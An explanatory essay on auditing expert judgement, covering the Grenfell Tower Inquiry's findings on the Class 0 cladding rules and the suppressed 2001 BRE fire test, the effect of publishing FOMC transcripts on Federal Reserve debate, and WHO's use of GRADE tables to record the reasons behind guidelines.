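Class 0 entered the national building regulations in 1965, with exact thicknesses for any layer that could burn. In 1985 the government moved the definition into guidance and dropped the requirement to consider a surface together with the material behind it. Anthony Burd, who was later responsible for the guidance, couldn't explain to the Inquiry why anyone had thought a standard for indoor linings was suitable for outside walls.

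The large test was a response to a 1991 fire that spread up all 11 storeys of Knowsley Heights, a block of flats on Merseyside with Class 0 cladding. The government paid BRE to study the problem. Raymond Connolly, a BRE scientist, built ten full-scale cladding systems and set fire to them. Eight used a plastic sheet with a Class 0 rating, and flames spread extensively over it in nearly all of those tests. He reported in 1994 that small-scale tests were inadequate on their own.

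BRE published a full-scale method in 1998, including the limit of 600°C within 15 minutes. Sarah Colwell, who had worked on it, could not tell the Inquiry precisely what these figures were based on. Connolly vaguely remembered calculating that flames which climbed 2.5 metres in 15 minutes were not spreading unduly, but could not remember how he had reached that conclusion. BRE had run further tests while developing the method, but the Inquiry received no records of them. Moore-Bick and colleagues had the impression that the criteria had emerged from discussion, without specific data or calculations to support them.

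The limits may still be sensible, since the people who agreed on them knew a lot about fire. But nobody can now tell whether they chose 15 minutes to give residents time to leave, to give firefighters time to arrive, or because decent 1990s cladding could meet that limit. If the reason was firefighters' arrival time, a much taller building might need a stricter limit. BRE kept the same criteria in the 2003 and 2013 editions of BR 135.

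### The test of 18 July 2001

In June 1999 a fire spread up the outside of Garnock Court, a block of flats in Scotland, and one resident died. A parliamentary select committee investigated, and in December it recommended requiring all cladding systems either to be entirely non-combustible or to pass the full-scale test, in place of the existing requirements in the guidance. It added that the government should take all reasonable steps without waiting for a fire that killed many people.

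The department responsible for building regulations kept Class 0 and mentioned the full-scale test as an alternative. The minister, Nick Raynsford, replied to the committee in April 2000 that nobody had suggested during a recent review that the guidance was unsafe. He also promised to consider giving the full-scale test more weight once it became a British Standard. His reply was public and stated what would prompt the department to reconsider, but it rested on poor advice. The only written submission to Raynsford that the Inquiry found described none of the committee's recommendations as substantial, and omitted the committee's view that untested cladding should be non-combustible.

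The department had meanwhile commissioned BRE to revise BR 135, which involved a survey of existing cladding and a series of tests. BRE sent out only 45 questionnaires and got 13 useful replies. In one, the engineering firm WS Atkins warned that flames spread rapidly on composite aluminium panels with combustible cores. Nobody contacted the firm to ask which panels it meant. Brian Martin, who worked on the survey, told the Inquiry he wished they had, Apps reported in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 69*.

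BRE then bought 11 products that their manufacturers sold as Class 0 and put them through the two small tests. Only four achieved Class 0, and one of the four was an ACM panel with a polyethylene core. On 18 July 2001, BRE tested a full-scale wall built with these panels. The temperature outside the wall exceeded the limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the test rig, and staff ended the test less than a minute later.

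The two tests had therefore produced opposite results for the same panel. A panel that failed so badly at full scale could still be used on a tower through the Class 0 route, and a builder who took that route had no reason to pay for the larger test.

### Who received the results

In September 2002, BRE reported to the department that the product had met Class 0 but was one of the worst performers in other tests, and that the matter might need further consideration. The report described the panel as "aluminium sheet", from which a reader could not have known that it had a plastic core.

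Burd, who had commissioned the work and received the report, knew that the fire had been fierce and fast. Martin was working part-time for both BRE and the department, and Colwell had shown him a piece of the panel. The department also discussed the report with an advisory group of 27 people from the construction industry and building owners, which had helped choose the products. Seven products had missed Class 0, but neither BRE nor the department told their makers.

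Nobody published the results. Inside Housing's *Recommendation to review guidance following ‘catastrophic’ test on Grenfell-style cladding* reports that they came to light after the department disclosed them to the Inquiry and someone leaked part of the data to the BBC in September 2021. The Independent reported that Burd admitted the department should have made them public in 2002. Publication would have given a fire engineer, or a manufacturer of safer panels, good evidence for demanding a change.

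BRE and the department each thought the other was responsible for the next step. Colwell and her manager, Debbie Smith, believed that BRE's job was to supply the data and the department's was to act on it. Burd believed that BRE should have explained what the data meant. Inside Housing's *Catastrophic fire test in 2002 meant government should have had no doubt* reported that the Inquiry heard the result had left the government "in no doubt at all" that these panels should never go on tall buildings. But Moore-Bick and colleagues found no formal advice to that effect, and weren't convinced that the department had understood the danger. If the 2002 report had stated the danger plainly, there would be no question about whether the department had been warned.

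Martin told the Inquiry that he thought the recommendation "just got missed", Inside Housing reported, and he denied hiding the data. Moore-Bick and colleagues considered three explanations: officials had not read the report carefully, had not grasped how serious it was, or had suppressed it. They found no evidence that the department had deliberately ignored a known danger, and thought it had probably shelved the results and then forgotten them.

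### How the guidance stayed the same

Officials had several later opportunities to remove Class 0. In 2002 they added European fire classes to the guidance and had to choose one to list alongside it. In a study funded jointly by government and industry, 35 of the products tested met Class 0. Of these, 31 reached European Class B or better, and the other four reached only C, D or E. The department chose Class B. The study had warned that a stricter choice would severely restrict the materials available, and the department does not seem to have checked whether the four products below Class B were in common use. It also limited the review to matching the two systems, so nobody asked whether Class 0 was suitable.

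Raynsford had promised to think again after the full-scale test became a British Standard, which it did in December 2002. Moore-Bick and colleagues found no sign that the department seriously considered the select committee's recommendation then or in later revisions.

The first edition of BRE's BR 135, published in 1988, warned that the two tests behind Class 0 gave information only about surfaces. Colwell and Martin left this warning out of the 2003 edition, and neither could give a satisfactory reason. Moore-Bick and colleagues thought that commercial considerations had probably played a part. Martin denied that he and Colwell had wanted to avoid upsetting the industry. No document gives a reason for the omission, so the finding rests on how consistently the department had defended Class 0.

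The guidance did change in 2006, but hardly anyone understood how. The previous year, fire had spread quickly up The Edge, a block of flats in Salford whose aluminium panels had polystyrene cores. Martin and Burd wanted to restrict such cores. Martin added the words "filler material" to a paragraph about insulation in a draft of 22 November 2006, and Burd approved the final wording on 18 December, as the proofs went to press. They skipped public consultation and review by the independent committee that normally checked changes. Martin accepted that they had done this quietly to avoid a fuss.

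According to Apps, in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap*, many readers took "filler" to mean a product that plugs gaps. In March 2016, when the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower was nearly finished, Martin first told an industry meeting that the word covered the cores of panels. If the department had published a reason with the change in 2006, even "to prevent another fire like the one at The Edge", builders would have known what the word meant. A consultation would probably also have drawn objections from panel manufacturers, but at least the department would have had to answer them in public.

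### Advice that nobody wrote down

BRE investigated the Garnock Court fire for the local council and found that the panels would probably never have met Class 0. It also suggested using non-combustible materials wherever possible. In August 2000, the department received a nearly identical report that omitted both points. Moore-Bick and colleagues concluded that someone had probably removed the references to Class 0 deliberately, but could not establish who had done so or why.

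Other advice was never written down. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London block, killed six people. Panels from the building burned strongly and shed flaming debris when BRE tested them. The department was paying BRE to report such problems, but David Crowder of BRE told Martin about the results only by telephone, that November. From 2012 the department told BRE not to make policy recommendations in this work unless asked, and as far as the Inquiry knew, it never asked.

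By then, Martin was the official everyone deferred to on the fire guidance. He drafted it, interpreted it and wrote the advice to ministers about complaints. After the Lakanal House inquests in 2013, the coroner asked the department to make the guidance on outside walls clearer. The department promised a new edition of the whole document by 2016 or 2017, but then merged the work into a larger review. It had not yet published a discussion paper when Grenfell Tower burned.

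One reason for the delay was a rule that ministers who wanted a new regulation had to remove others. Officials believed that the rule covered fire safety guidance and that proposing stricter rules was almost hopeless. Eric Pickles, the minister in charge until 2015, told the Inquiry that this belief was "ludicrous". But the files held letters in which he had asked the government's deregulation committees to clear changes to the building regulations and guidance. The Inquiry could therefore reject his account without choosing between two people's memories.

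### What the audit required

The Inquiry heard evidence and statements on 312 days in its second phase, between January 2020 and November 2022. Soon after the hearings began, they stopped for about five weeks while the Attorney General arranged that prosecutors would not use witnesses' evidence against them. Between June 2023 and April 2024, the Inquiry's solicitors wrote to 247 people and organisations it might criticise and sent them the relevant draft chapters. The Inquiry changed some conclusions after reading the replies. It published its seven-volume report on 4 September 2024, more than seven years after the fire. The whole Inquiry cost well over £100 million.

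The Inquiry gave the public far more information than any access request or appeal described so far. It published the witness statements and documents it used in evidence, so readers can check its findings. It compared versions of reports that nobody outside BRE had seen side by side. It also found papers that no department would have volunteered, such as a handwritten note from 1991 about a press office request to "play down the issue" of the Knowsley Heights fire.

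The Inquiry had legal powers and money, but it could not recover reasons that nobody had written down. Witnesses were asked about events up to 30 years earlier, and many said they could not remember them, though forgetting may have suited some of them. The Inquiry could therefore establish the exact date of the "filler" amendment but could not explain the 600°C limit.

An inquiry like this also needs a minister to set it up, which usually happens only after a disaster. Between March 2014 and April 2017, a group of MPs interested in fire safety wrote to the department at least 14 times, and Class 0 was among their complaints. The department sent dismissive replies, several of them drafted by Martin. The MPs had no power to demand the 2002 report and no reason to suspect that it existed.

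### How the criticised bodies responded

The department admitted that its reply to the coroner had been unclear, and that officials had felt unable to propose new rules because of the pressure to deregulate. Since the fire, it had also argued that the words "filler material" ruled out panels with polyethylene cores. Moore-Bick and colleagues rejected this because an ordinary reader would not understand the words that way.

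BRE's witnesses said that policy was the government's responsibility. That division of labour is reasonable if the experts give clear warnings, but BRE's had been very faint. The Inquiry also found that some manufacturers had misled the market. Arconic, which made the Grenfell panels, denied selling an unsafe product or deceiving anyone. Kingspan, which supplied some of the insulation, acknowledged past failings in part of its British business but said they had not caused the tragedy.

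*Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2* (Tresham, 2026) reports that the government accepted the Inquiry's findings in February 2025 and committed to acting on all 58 recommendations.

### The position in 2026

The government has banned ACM with an unmodified polyethylene core from the outside walls of buildings of any height, and most combustible materials from those of tall residential buildings. Class 0 stayed in the guidance on outside walls until December 2018, and in March 2025 the government removed the last of the old national classes for how products react to fire. BS 8414 is still used, but mainly for buildings that the ban on combustible materials does not cover.

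Within weeks of the fire, the department began publishing results from a new series of full-scale BS 8414 tests it had commissioned on combinations of ACM and insulation. Anyone can read the reports, such as BRE Global's *DCLGtest2 BS 8414 Part 1 test report Issue1.2* (2017). Manufacturers' own test results are not public in the same way. The Inquiry recommended that a product's certificate should include all the test results that support it, and that manufacturers should have to give a new regulator the product's full testing history. With that history, a regulator could have seen the failed tests that came before a pass.

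The government plans a single regulator for buildings, products and professionals, but has decided that the regulator should not test or certify products itself because of the conflict of interest. Tresham gives this reason, and BRE's record supports it. In February 2026 only about a third of construction products were regulated, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Government cracks down on unsafe and unregulated building products*. The ministry was consulting on a general safety requirement for the rest. It had completed 12 of the 58 recommendations and expected to complete more than 40 by the end of the year.

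The Inquiry also recommended that the government keep a public record of recommendations made by select committees, coroners and inquiries, and of its response to each, with reasons for any it rejects. The Cabinet Office's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025) has a dashboard for the Inquiry's own recommendations, which officials last updated on 13 October 2026. A similar list in 2002 would have shown that Raynsford's promise to look again at the large test was overdue.

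## What publishing transcripts did to debate at the US Federal Reserve

If BRE had recorded the meetings at which its scientists settled on a limit of 600°C within 15 minutes, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry might have learned what the witnesses had forgotten. But the scientists might have talked differently if they had expected outsiders to hear the recording. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, made this objection to a congressional committee in 1993 (quoted in Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*). He said that his colleagues tested ideas on each other, rejected many and often changed their minds. If they had to worry about half-formed ideas becoming public, he said, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He also predicted that members would settle matters in private conversations and use the meeting to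 announce the result.

If Greenspan was right, a transcript could mislead an auditor, because it would look complete but leave out the real debate. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) presents a mathematical model of a committee whose members want outsiders to think them competent. Competent people who examine the same facts should usually agree, so open disagreement makes the members look less competent. So when the public can read the debate, they hold a "pre-meeting" without minutes and then show no disagreement in the recorded meeting. If every member attends the pre-meeting, publication achieves nothing. If only some attend, they commit themselves before hearing the others, and the decision is typically worse than one the whole committee would have made in private.

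### How the transcripts came to light

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets a target for short-term US interest rates. Seven governors, who work in Washington, and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks all join in the discussion, but only 12 of them vote at any one time.

From the mid-1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did reuse them, but kept nearly verbatim typed transcripts. Most members learned this on a conference call on 15 October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts once they were five years old. From the November meeting on, members could expect it to publish their new remarks too, although the committee didn't formally decide this until February 1995.

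This gave economists a natural experiment, an event outside their control that abruptly changes one condition. The members had not asked for the change, and only a few had known about the transcripts beforehand. The earlier transcripts are also unusually candid, because almost everyone thought the conversation was private.

### Fewer members disagreed aloud

In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) used the transcripts to record whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a higher or lower one. Members dissented in 7.5 per cent of official votes, but in discussion they disagreed with him about 30 per cent of the time, so an auditor who sees only the votes will miss much of the disagreement. Meade cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 9 per cent in official decisions and 40 per cent in private conference votes.

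Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these data from 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 to compare how often members voiced disagreement with Greenspan before and after the change. They concluded that publication had made members less willing to dissent. In the 2004 version of the paper, they reported this for both interest rates and the "bias", the committee's signal about its likely next move.

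Swank and colleagues give counts from the same dataset that show the size of the drop. They compared 32 meetings in 1989–92 with 32 in 1994–97 and counted only voting members. Voiced dissents fell from 48 to 27, or from about 15 to 8 per cent of the opinions members gave. Dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13. (These rates for voiced dissent are well below Meade's 30 per cent, so the level depends heavily on what one counts.)

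Swank and colleagues doubted that voiced dissent fell because policy had become less controversial. They thought policy had, if anything, become harder, since the committee raised rates seven times in the second period and not once in the first. New appointments are a more serious alternative explanation, because President Clinton chose several new governors in those years, and governors account for more than half of the fall.

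*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) examines 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 and controls for economic forecasts and members' backgrounds. It estimates that governors' disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points, from 29 per cent, and presidents' by about 4 points, so the drop is probably real.

### Better prepared, and less of a conversation

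Hansen and colleagues looked at everything members said. They expected publication to make members prepare better, because outsiders could judge their work (the discipline effect), and to make them avoid standing out, for fear of being the only one who was wrong (the conformity effect).

The structure of the meetings helped to separate discipline from conformity. Members first discussed the economy, using information they had gathered for weeks, and then discussed interest rates. Greenspan spoke first in the second part, and the others had to react to his proposal. Discipline should therefore be easiest to see in the economic discussion, and conformity in the policy discussion.

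Hansen and colleagues counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a program to group the vocabulary into 40 topics by which words tended to occur together. This let them measure how wide a range of topics each member covered and how closely members' topics matched. They compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after, and included only the 19 members who were serving when the news came out, to limit the influence of new appointments.

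A before-and-after comparison can still mislead, because the economy had changed and the Fed had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newer members have more reason to worry about what outsiders will read in the transcripts, because outsiders know less about newer members' ability. The "newer members" columns in the table show how much more a member changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. All figures are percentages of the average before November 1993.

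| | Economy: all members | Economy: newer members, extra change | Policy: all members | Policy: newer members, extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | No clear difference | +30% | No clear difference |
| Statements | No clear change | No clear difference | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | No clear difference | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

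Members spoke for longer in the policy discussion but asked each other fewer questions, which suggests that they were reading out prepared remarks. Newer members also covered fewer topics in that discussion and used less of the language associated with dissent, but in the economic discussion they brought in more data and covered a wider range of topics.

Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, to see whether newcomers' behaviour was already shifting in the same direction. Most of the differences shrank or reversed. But the extra use of numbers in the economic discussion was 47.5 per cent, almost the same as the real result, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. That part of the evidence for better preparation is therefore weaker than it looks in the table.

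Their conformity result also depends on how dissent is measured. When they compared newcomers with veterans using Meade and Stasavage's measure, the difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. They found a clear effect only with a finer measure, which uses a member's choice of topics to estimate how likely that member was to dissent.

To weigh discipline against conformity, Hansen and colleagues gave each member an influence score, which was higher if colleagues, especially influential ones, later took up the member's topics. After 1993, newer members' scores rose relative to veterans', and so did their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the discipline effect was probably stronger, but they did not claim that monetary policy had improved.

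It is hard to know how far to rely on the score. A newcomer's topics might come up again because the newcomer had found something important or had learned to guess what Greenspan would want to discuss.

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to measure the quality of the decisions themselves, using a statistical model in which members care about both policy and reputation. They estimate that publication made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, mainly because members suppressed their own leanings to look competent and unbiased, although it did harm in booms. This finding depends on the model's estimate of what the right policy was. If that estimate is correct, some of the disagreement that disappeared had come from members' biases, and losing it did no harm.

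### Did the real debate move elsewhere?

Greenspan's other prediction is harder to test because private conversations leave no transcript. The most direct evidence comes from Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, whose memoir Swank and colleagues quote. Greenspan visited the governors before FOMC meetings to make sure he had the votes. Later he used the governors' Monday meeting for this, which took place the day before the full committee met and did not include the regional presidents. Meyer called the Monday discussions "a much truer give-and-take" than the FOMC's, which consisted of "prepackaged presentations".

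This shows that serious debate took place off the transcript, but not that publication caused this. Meyer arrived after 1993, and Greenspan may have made the same visits in 1990. The figures on dissent do fit the prediction. Governors, who took part in the private talks, voiced 17 dissents in the first period and 5 in the second, while dissents voiced by presidents fell only from 31 to 22.

Swank and colleagues also pointed out that the number of cases in which a member spoke against Greenspan's proposal and then voted for it fell from 27 to 16, which they took as a sign that members were settling their positions beforehand. But these cases made up 56 per cent of voiced dissents in the first period and 59 per cent in the second, so members who spoke against Greenspan's proposal were about as likely as before to vote for it.

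Private talks with the governors also cannot explain everything Hansen and colleagues found, because their main results became stronger when they left out every governor except Greenspan. The FOMC broadly follows a US open-government law that rules out an informal meeting of the whole committee beforehand. Some debate probably moved out of the official meetings, but nobody has been able to measure how much.

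### Why a standards committee might react differently

No such law restrains a standards committee. Its members may have months between meetings, and many see each other at trade associations, as the tobacco companies did at CORESTA. If a committee began to publish transcripts, its members could move their discussions off the record more easily than the FOMC could.

An engineer who admits that a competitor's test is better may help the standards committee but annoy their employer. The Fed's regional Reserve Bank presidents are in a roughly similar position, since local boards appoint them. Iaryczower and colleagues found that presidents' recommendations followed local unemployment more closely once the public could read them. The typical president's recommendation ranged from 0.14 percentage points above the committee's chosen rate in the regions with the lowest relative unemployment to 0.14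 below it in those with the highest. A transcript might similarly encourage engineers to argue their employers' case more faithfully. The effect may be modest, though, because employers can already ask their engineers what happened.

Conformity would also do more damage in an ISO working group than on the FOMC, because the group can treat silence as agreement, whereas a reluctant FOMC member still has to vote. An expert who won't object at a minuted meeting also can't delay consensus under ISO's rules.

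The discipline effect might also be weaker. FOMC members have research staff, while a volunteer from a small laboratory may have one free evening to read the draft. Publication could push that volunteer to prepare, or to resign and leave the work to companies that can afford to have statements written for them. The IETF's open mailing lists show that many experts will argue in public, but not how many others stay away because the debate is public.

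### Publishing less than a full transcript

Delayed release is the option with the best evidence, but five years was not long enough to prevent the changes in debate at the Fed. Five years is also far too long for someone who has eight weeks to appeal against an ISO decision. Delayed transcripts are more useful for learning how a committee thinks. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, Yuriy Gorodnichenko describes how FOMC transcripts reveal lasting differences in members' beliefs about how monetary policy affects the economy. The committee's statements typically sound unanimous and hide these differences.

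The Bank of England's rate-setting committee has tended to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared explanations on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only, after eight years. Hansen and colleagues favour this split because prepared statements benefit from the discipline of publication and have little spontaneity to lose. A standards committee could ask members for written positions on the main choices and publish them with the draft, without the delay. Employers would probably vet these positions, but the public would at least learn what each company wanted.

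Publishing minutes without names would probably not make members much less candid. The Fed already released minutes before 1993, when members believed their individual remarks would stay private, and they asked more questions and voiced more dissent then than they did afterwards. But an auditor also needs to know whose interests an argument served. If the helmet committee's minutes record a worry that laboratories' towers are too short for a 2-metre drop, it matters whether the worry came from a laboratory or from a manufacturer whose helmets would fail. The secretary could record each speaker's type of employer instead of a name. That is more than JTC 21's confidentiality rule allows participants to reveal, and it would still identify the only consumer representative at a meeting.

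In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes used a model and a laboratory experiment to compare full secrecy, full publicity, and publishing members' votes but not their discussion. In their model, publishing the votes alone was enough to stop members from pooling what they knew. Publicity did make committees less likely to abandon the status quo by mistake, which is useful when a wrong change would be expensive.

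A committee can also publish a decision record that gives its reasons without quoting anyone, so that members can still think aloud and change their minds in private. None of the Fed studies tests this option. The closest comparison is the economic discussion at Fed meetings, for which members prepared in advance. Publishing transcripts seems to have brought more evidence and more topics into that discussion.

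A committee may publish respectable reasons in place of its real ones. The helmet committee could cite injury data and not mention the manufacturer's cheaper range. Letting dissenters add a statement would make this harder, because they were at the meeting. ISO could also keep any recording sealed until the time for appeals has passed, instead of destroying it once the minutes are approved. An appeal panel could then check the published reasons against what people said. Some experts would still speak more carefully, but they would have less to fear from a recording that an appeal panel might hear than from a transcript that will eventually be public.

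## Clinical guidelines that publish their evidence and judgements

Many medical panels publish the reasons for each recommendation in a set format but keep their discussions private. The World Health Organization moved towards publishing its reasons this way after a study showed how little of their reasoning its experts had been writing down.

WHO issues recommendations on subjects from malaria drugs to tobacco laws, and poorer countries in particular rely on them. *The use of evidence in WHO recommendations* (Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim, 2007), in *The Lancet*, examined how WHO departments wrote these recommendations. Between September 2003 and February 2004, the researchers interviewed department directors or their delegates. Sixteen of the departments made formal recommendations, in close to 180 reports a year. The researchers also read four treatment guidelines, on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria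 and childhood illness. They chose treatments because these were most likely to have good evidence.

Almost every department convened a meeting of experts, but only a few had commissioned a systematic review, which uses a stated method to find and assess all the studies on a question. Three of the four guidelines had no methods section, and none explicitly linked its recommendations to evidence. One director said that a group seeking consensus usually ended up with the lowest common denominator or the views of a "strong" person at the table. Another expected no harm from the advice "since the recommendations were made by the top experts". The experts in one department had considered harms only implicitly, because they feared that emphasising the risks would make the recommendations less useful to countries campaigning for disease control.

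WHO approved rules in 2003 that called for systematic reviews. None of the directors reported using the rules, and nobody at WHO monitored whether they did. The four guidelines are poor evidence that WHO ignored the rules, since they came out between 1997 and 2003 and could hardly have followed them. The interviews are better evidence, because only two directors even planned to use the rules.

The *Lancet*'s editor, Richard Horton, called the study "a pretty seismic event" (Imaging Technology News, 2007). WHO set up a Guidelines Review Committee that year to oversee the process and approve each guideline. A *Lancet* editorial welcomed the committee but warned that the work would need considerable resources, according to Scitizen's *WHO-Recommendations not Based on Best Evidence*. WHO also began to make wider use of GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation),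 a rating system it had adopted in 2003.

### How GRADE works

A panel first defines its question by specifying the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcomes that matter. It then rates the evidence and the recommendation separately.

1. **Starting level.** The certainty of the evidence on each outcome can be high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, start at high. Observational studies, which follow people whose treatment the researchers did not assign, start at low.
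2. **Adjustments.** *Pain, Agitation, Delirium, and Iatrogenic Withdrawal Syndrome Management in Children*, a protocol for a European guideline, lists five reasons to lower the rating: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision, and signs that researchers left some results unpublished. Three reasons can raise it: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and likely distortions that would have hidden the effect.
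3. **Overall certainty.** The panel takes the lowest rating among the outcomes it considers critical.
4. **Strength.** In WHO's guideline *Hypertension Pharmacological Treatment in Adults*, a strong recommendation means the panel is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms. A conditional (or "weak") one means that they probably do.

People can disagree about how to apply the rules. One WHO panel considered a preventive tuberculosis drug for children with HIV and rated the evidence very low because no trials applied directly to children. *Clinical practice and public health guidelines* (Alexander, 2015), a doctoral thesis on WHO's use of GRADE, reports that reviewers would have rated it moderate because trials in adults were only somewhat indirect evidence.

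The strength of a recommendation matters because a health ministry may put a strong one into practice without further debate. GRADE's guidance therefore discourages panels from making strong recommendations when certainty is low or very low. It allows five exceptions, such as when a treatment might save a dying patient or when weak evidence suggests that an option could do catastrophic harm.

### The Evidence to Decision table

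The GRADE group later developed the Evidence to Decision table, which has a row for each criterion a panel should consider. *Investigating how the GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework is used in Clinical Guidelines* (Murray, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) lists nine criteria: the priority of the problem, benefits and harms, certainty of the evidence, how much people value the outcomes, the balance of effects, resources, equity, acceptability and feasibility.

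Each row has three parts. In the first, the panel chooses its judgement from preset answers. The blank table in *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, for example, offers "trivial", "small", "moderate", "large", "varies" and "don't know" for the size of the benefits. A technical team enters the research evidence in the second part. The third is for additional considerations, including routine data, assumptions and the logic behind the judgement. Panels may also report dissenting views and votes (Moberg, Oxman, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2018, *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework for health system and public health decisions*).

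A WHO panel recommended cryotherapy (freezing) over no treatment for women with abnormal cervical cells that can become cancer. The panel wrote its explanation, which Alexander quotes, before GRADE published the table in 2016, but the explanation fits into the same columns.

| Criterion | Judgement | Research evidence | Additional considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Very high | None cited | Treatment is expected to prevent cervical cancer |
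| Harms | Uncertain | Very low-quality evidence on miscarriage and infertility; limited data on HIV | Miscarriage and infertility seemed no more common than in other women; no sign of extra HIV transmission |
| Certainty | Very low | As above | None |
| Values, resources, equity, acceptability, feasibility | None given | None cited | None |
| **Recommendation** | **Strong, for cryotherapy** | | |

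Readers can see from the gaps what to ask next. The panel may have thought the possible harms too minor to be critical, or been confident that they wouldn't happen. Alexander's team could not tell which from the explanation, and the answer matters to a woman who hopes to have children.

### Counting the strong recommendations

Alexander and colleagues collected WHO's guidelines from 2007 to 2012 and found 43 that rated both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendations. These contained 456 recommendations, 289 of them strong. The panels had rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for 160 of the strong recommendations, or 55 per cent.

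Panels paid some attention to the certainty of the evidence. They made 84 per cent of their recommendations strong when certainty was high or moderate, and 53 per cent when it was low or very low. But a quick update in 2013 found no improvement, with 52 of 64 new strong recommendations based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

In 2003, Oxman and colleagues needed interviews to find out whether a department had looked for evidence at all. Alexander's team could make this count from the finished guidelines because the panels had put the two ratings next to each other.

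The team then examined the reasons. Panels had given some explanation for 132 of the 160 recommendations, from a few lines to a longer discussion. Reviewers sorted all 160 as follows:

| Reviewers' verdict | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fits one of GRADE's five exceptions | 25 | A fluoroquinolone antibiotic for drug-resistant tuberculosis |
| Evidence was better than the panel's rating | 33 | HIV testing for couples, which had support from a randomised trial |
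| Good practice that didn't need a rating | 29 | Separating patients with tuberculosis symptoms from others |
| Should have been conditional | 73 | Massaging the womb to treat bleeding after childbirth |

The 62 recommendations in the two middle rows are mostly a documentation problem, because the advice deserved to be strong. The 73 in the last row, 16 per cent of the sample, are more serious. The reviewers worried that massage might delay more effective treatment. Someone on WHO's side argued in a later interview that it costs nothing and causes little discomfort. A midwife can weigh these arguments, whereas no one could weigh the arguments for the 600°C limit in the cladding test.

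The reviewers also found that in 89 of the 160 cases neither the recommendation nor the text around it made clear what the alternative was. For example, a panel might advise repeated home visits to promote contraception to teenage mothers without saying whether it had compared them with fewer visits or none.

The audit has limits. Its team included Gordon Guyatt, who helped develop GRADE, and a member of WHO's guideline staff. It measured whether panels followed GRADE, not whether their advice was right. Alexander accepts that GRADE may be too hard on observational studies, in which case some of the 73 deserved to be strong. The problem isn't unique to WHO. At the Endocrine Society, a medical association, 121 of 206 strong recommendations rested on evidence of low or very low certainty, though reviewers thought only 33 of them should have been conditional.

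Panels can limit what they recommend when the evidence is weak. *World Health Organization recommendations on the treatment of drug-resistant tuberculosis, 2020 update* describes two new recommendations, both conditional and based on evidence of very low certainty. The panel published its tables in annexes. It made no recommendation on two other questions, partly because it could not rule out distortions in the data.

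### How fully panels complete the tables

*Guidelines that use the GRADE approach often fail to provide complete economic information for recommendations* (2021) looked at what 142 guidelines recorded about cost. Some economic information appeared in 91 per cent, but panels had completed the preset judgements in only 70 per cent. They had added remarks to justify the recommendation, which an outsider most needs, in only 38 per cent. Only two guidelines rated the certainty of the economic evidence. These figures cover only cost, which may be one of the harder parts for doctors to fill in.

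Panels also spend very different amounts of time on different rows of the table. Murray and colleagues cite the first study of live panel discussions using the table, *Evidence to Decision framework provides a structured "roadmap" for making GRADE guidelines recommendations*. Research evidence took 53 per cent of the discussion time and equity 2 per cent. When two completed rows are the same size, a reader can't tell that the panel spent much longer on one of them.

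That supports the complaint that a table can look more rigorous than the thinking behind it. *Lost in Translation*, another audit of WHO guidelines, found a similar pattern outside the tables. When panels described how common a disease was or what caused it, they often left out the margins of error and presented associations as causes. Readers who trust the tables may assume that panels took the same care with the rest of the document.

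An empty cell in the table is at least visible. In 57 per cent of the guidelines in the cost survey, panels noted somewhere that they had found no information, which is useful to an auditor. In *The GRADE evidence-to-decision framework*, Neumann and colleagues tried the table with 15 real panels. The panels' methods experts found that it broke a complicated process into fairly simple steps, though some rows confused people and the developers revised them. Murray and colleagues also cite research linking such tables to better guidelines, but the organisations that use them may have been more careful anyway.

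Workload is a more practical objection. One of Alexander's interviewees had spent a whole afternoon of a meeting explaining GRADE, and another said that framing the questions took longer than reviewing the evidence. *A scoping review and survey on Evidence-to-Decision Frameworks in public health* (Bracchiglione, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that users complained about length and lack of time, and that domineering members remained a problem. Users liked being able to drop rows that didn't matter for their decision. Dropping rows is sensible if the panel records which ones it dropped, because otherwise it can leave out an awkward one.

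### Reasons written after the decision

A panel could also decide first and fill in the table afterwards. The written reasons might then be good but have played no part in the decision.

Alexander's team interviewed 11 panel chairs and two WHO officers about strong recommendations based on evidence of low or very low certainty. The interviewees agreed that the guidelines had not fully explained their reasons for these recommendations. Some described political pressure, or a fear that ministries short of money would ignore conditional recommendations. One thought that a conditional recommendation "isn't worth the paper it is written on". The interviewee for the tuberculosis drug for children said that the panel had been more than moderately confident in the evidence, although it officially rated the certainty as very low. The published rating therefore misstated the panel's confidence, and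 readers could not have known this from the guideline.

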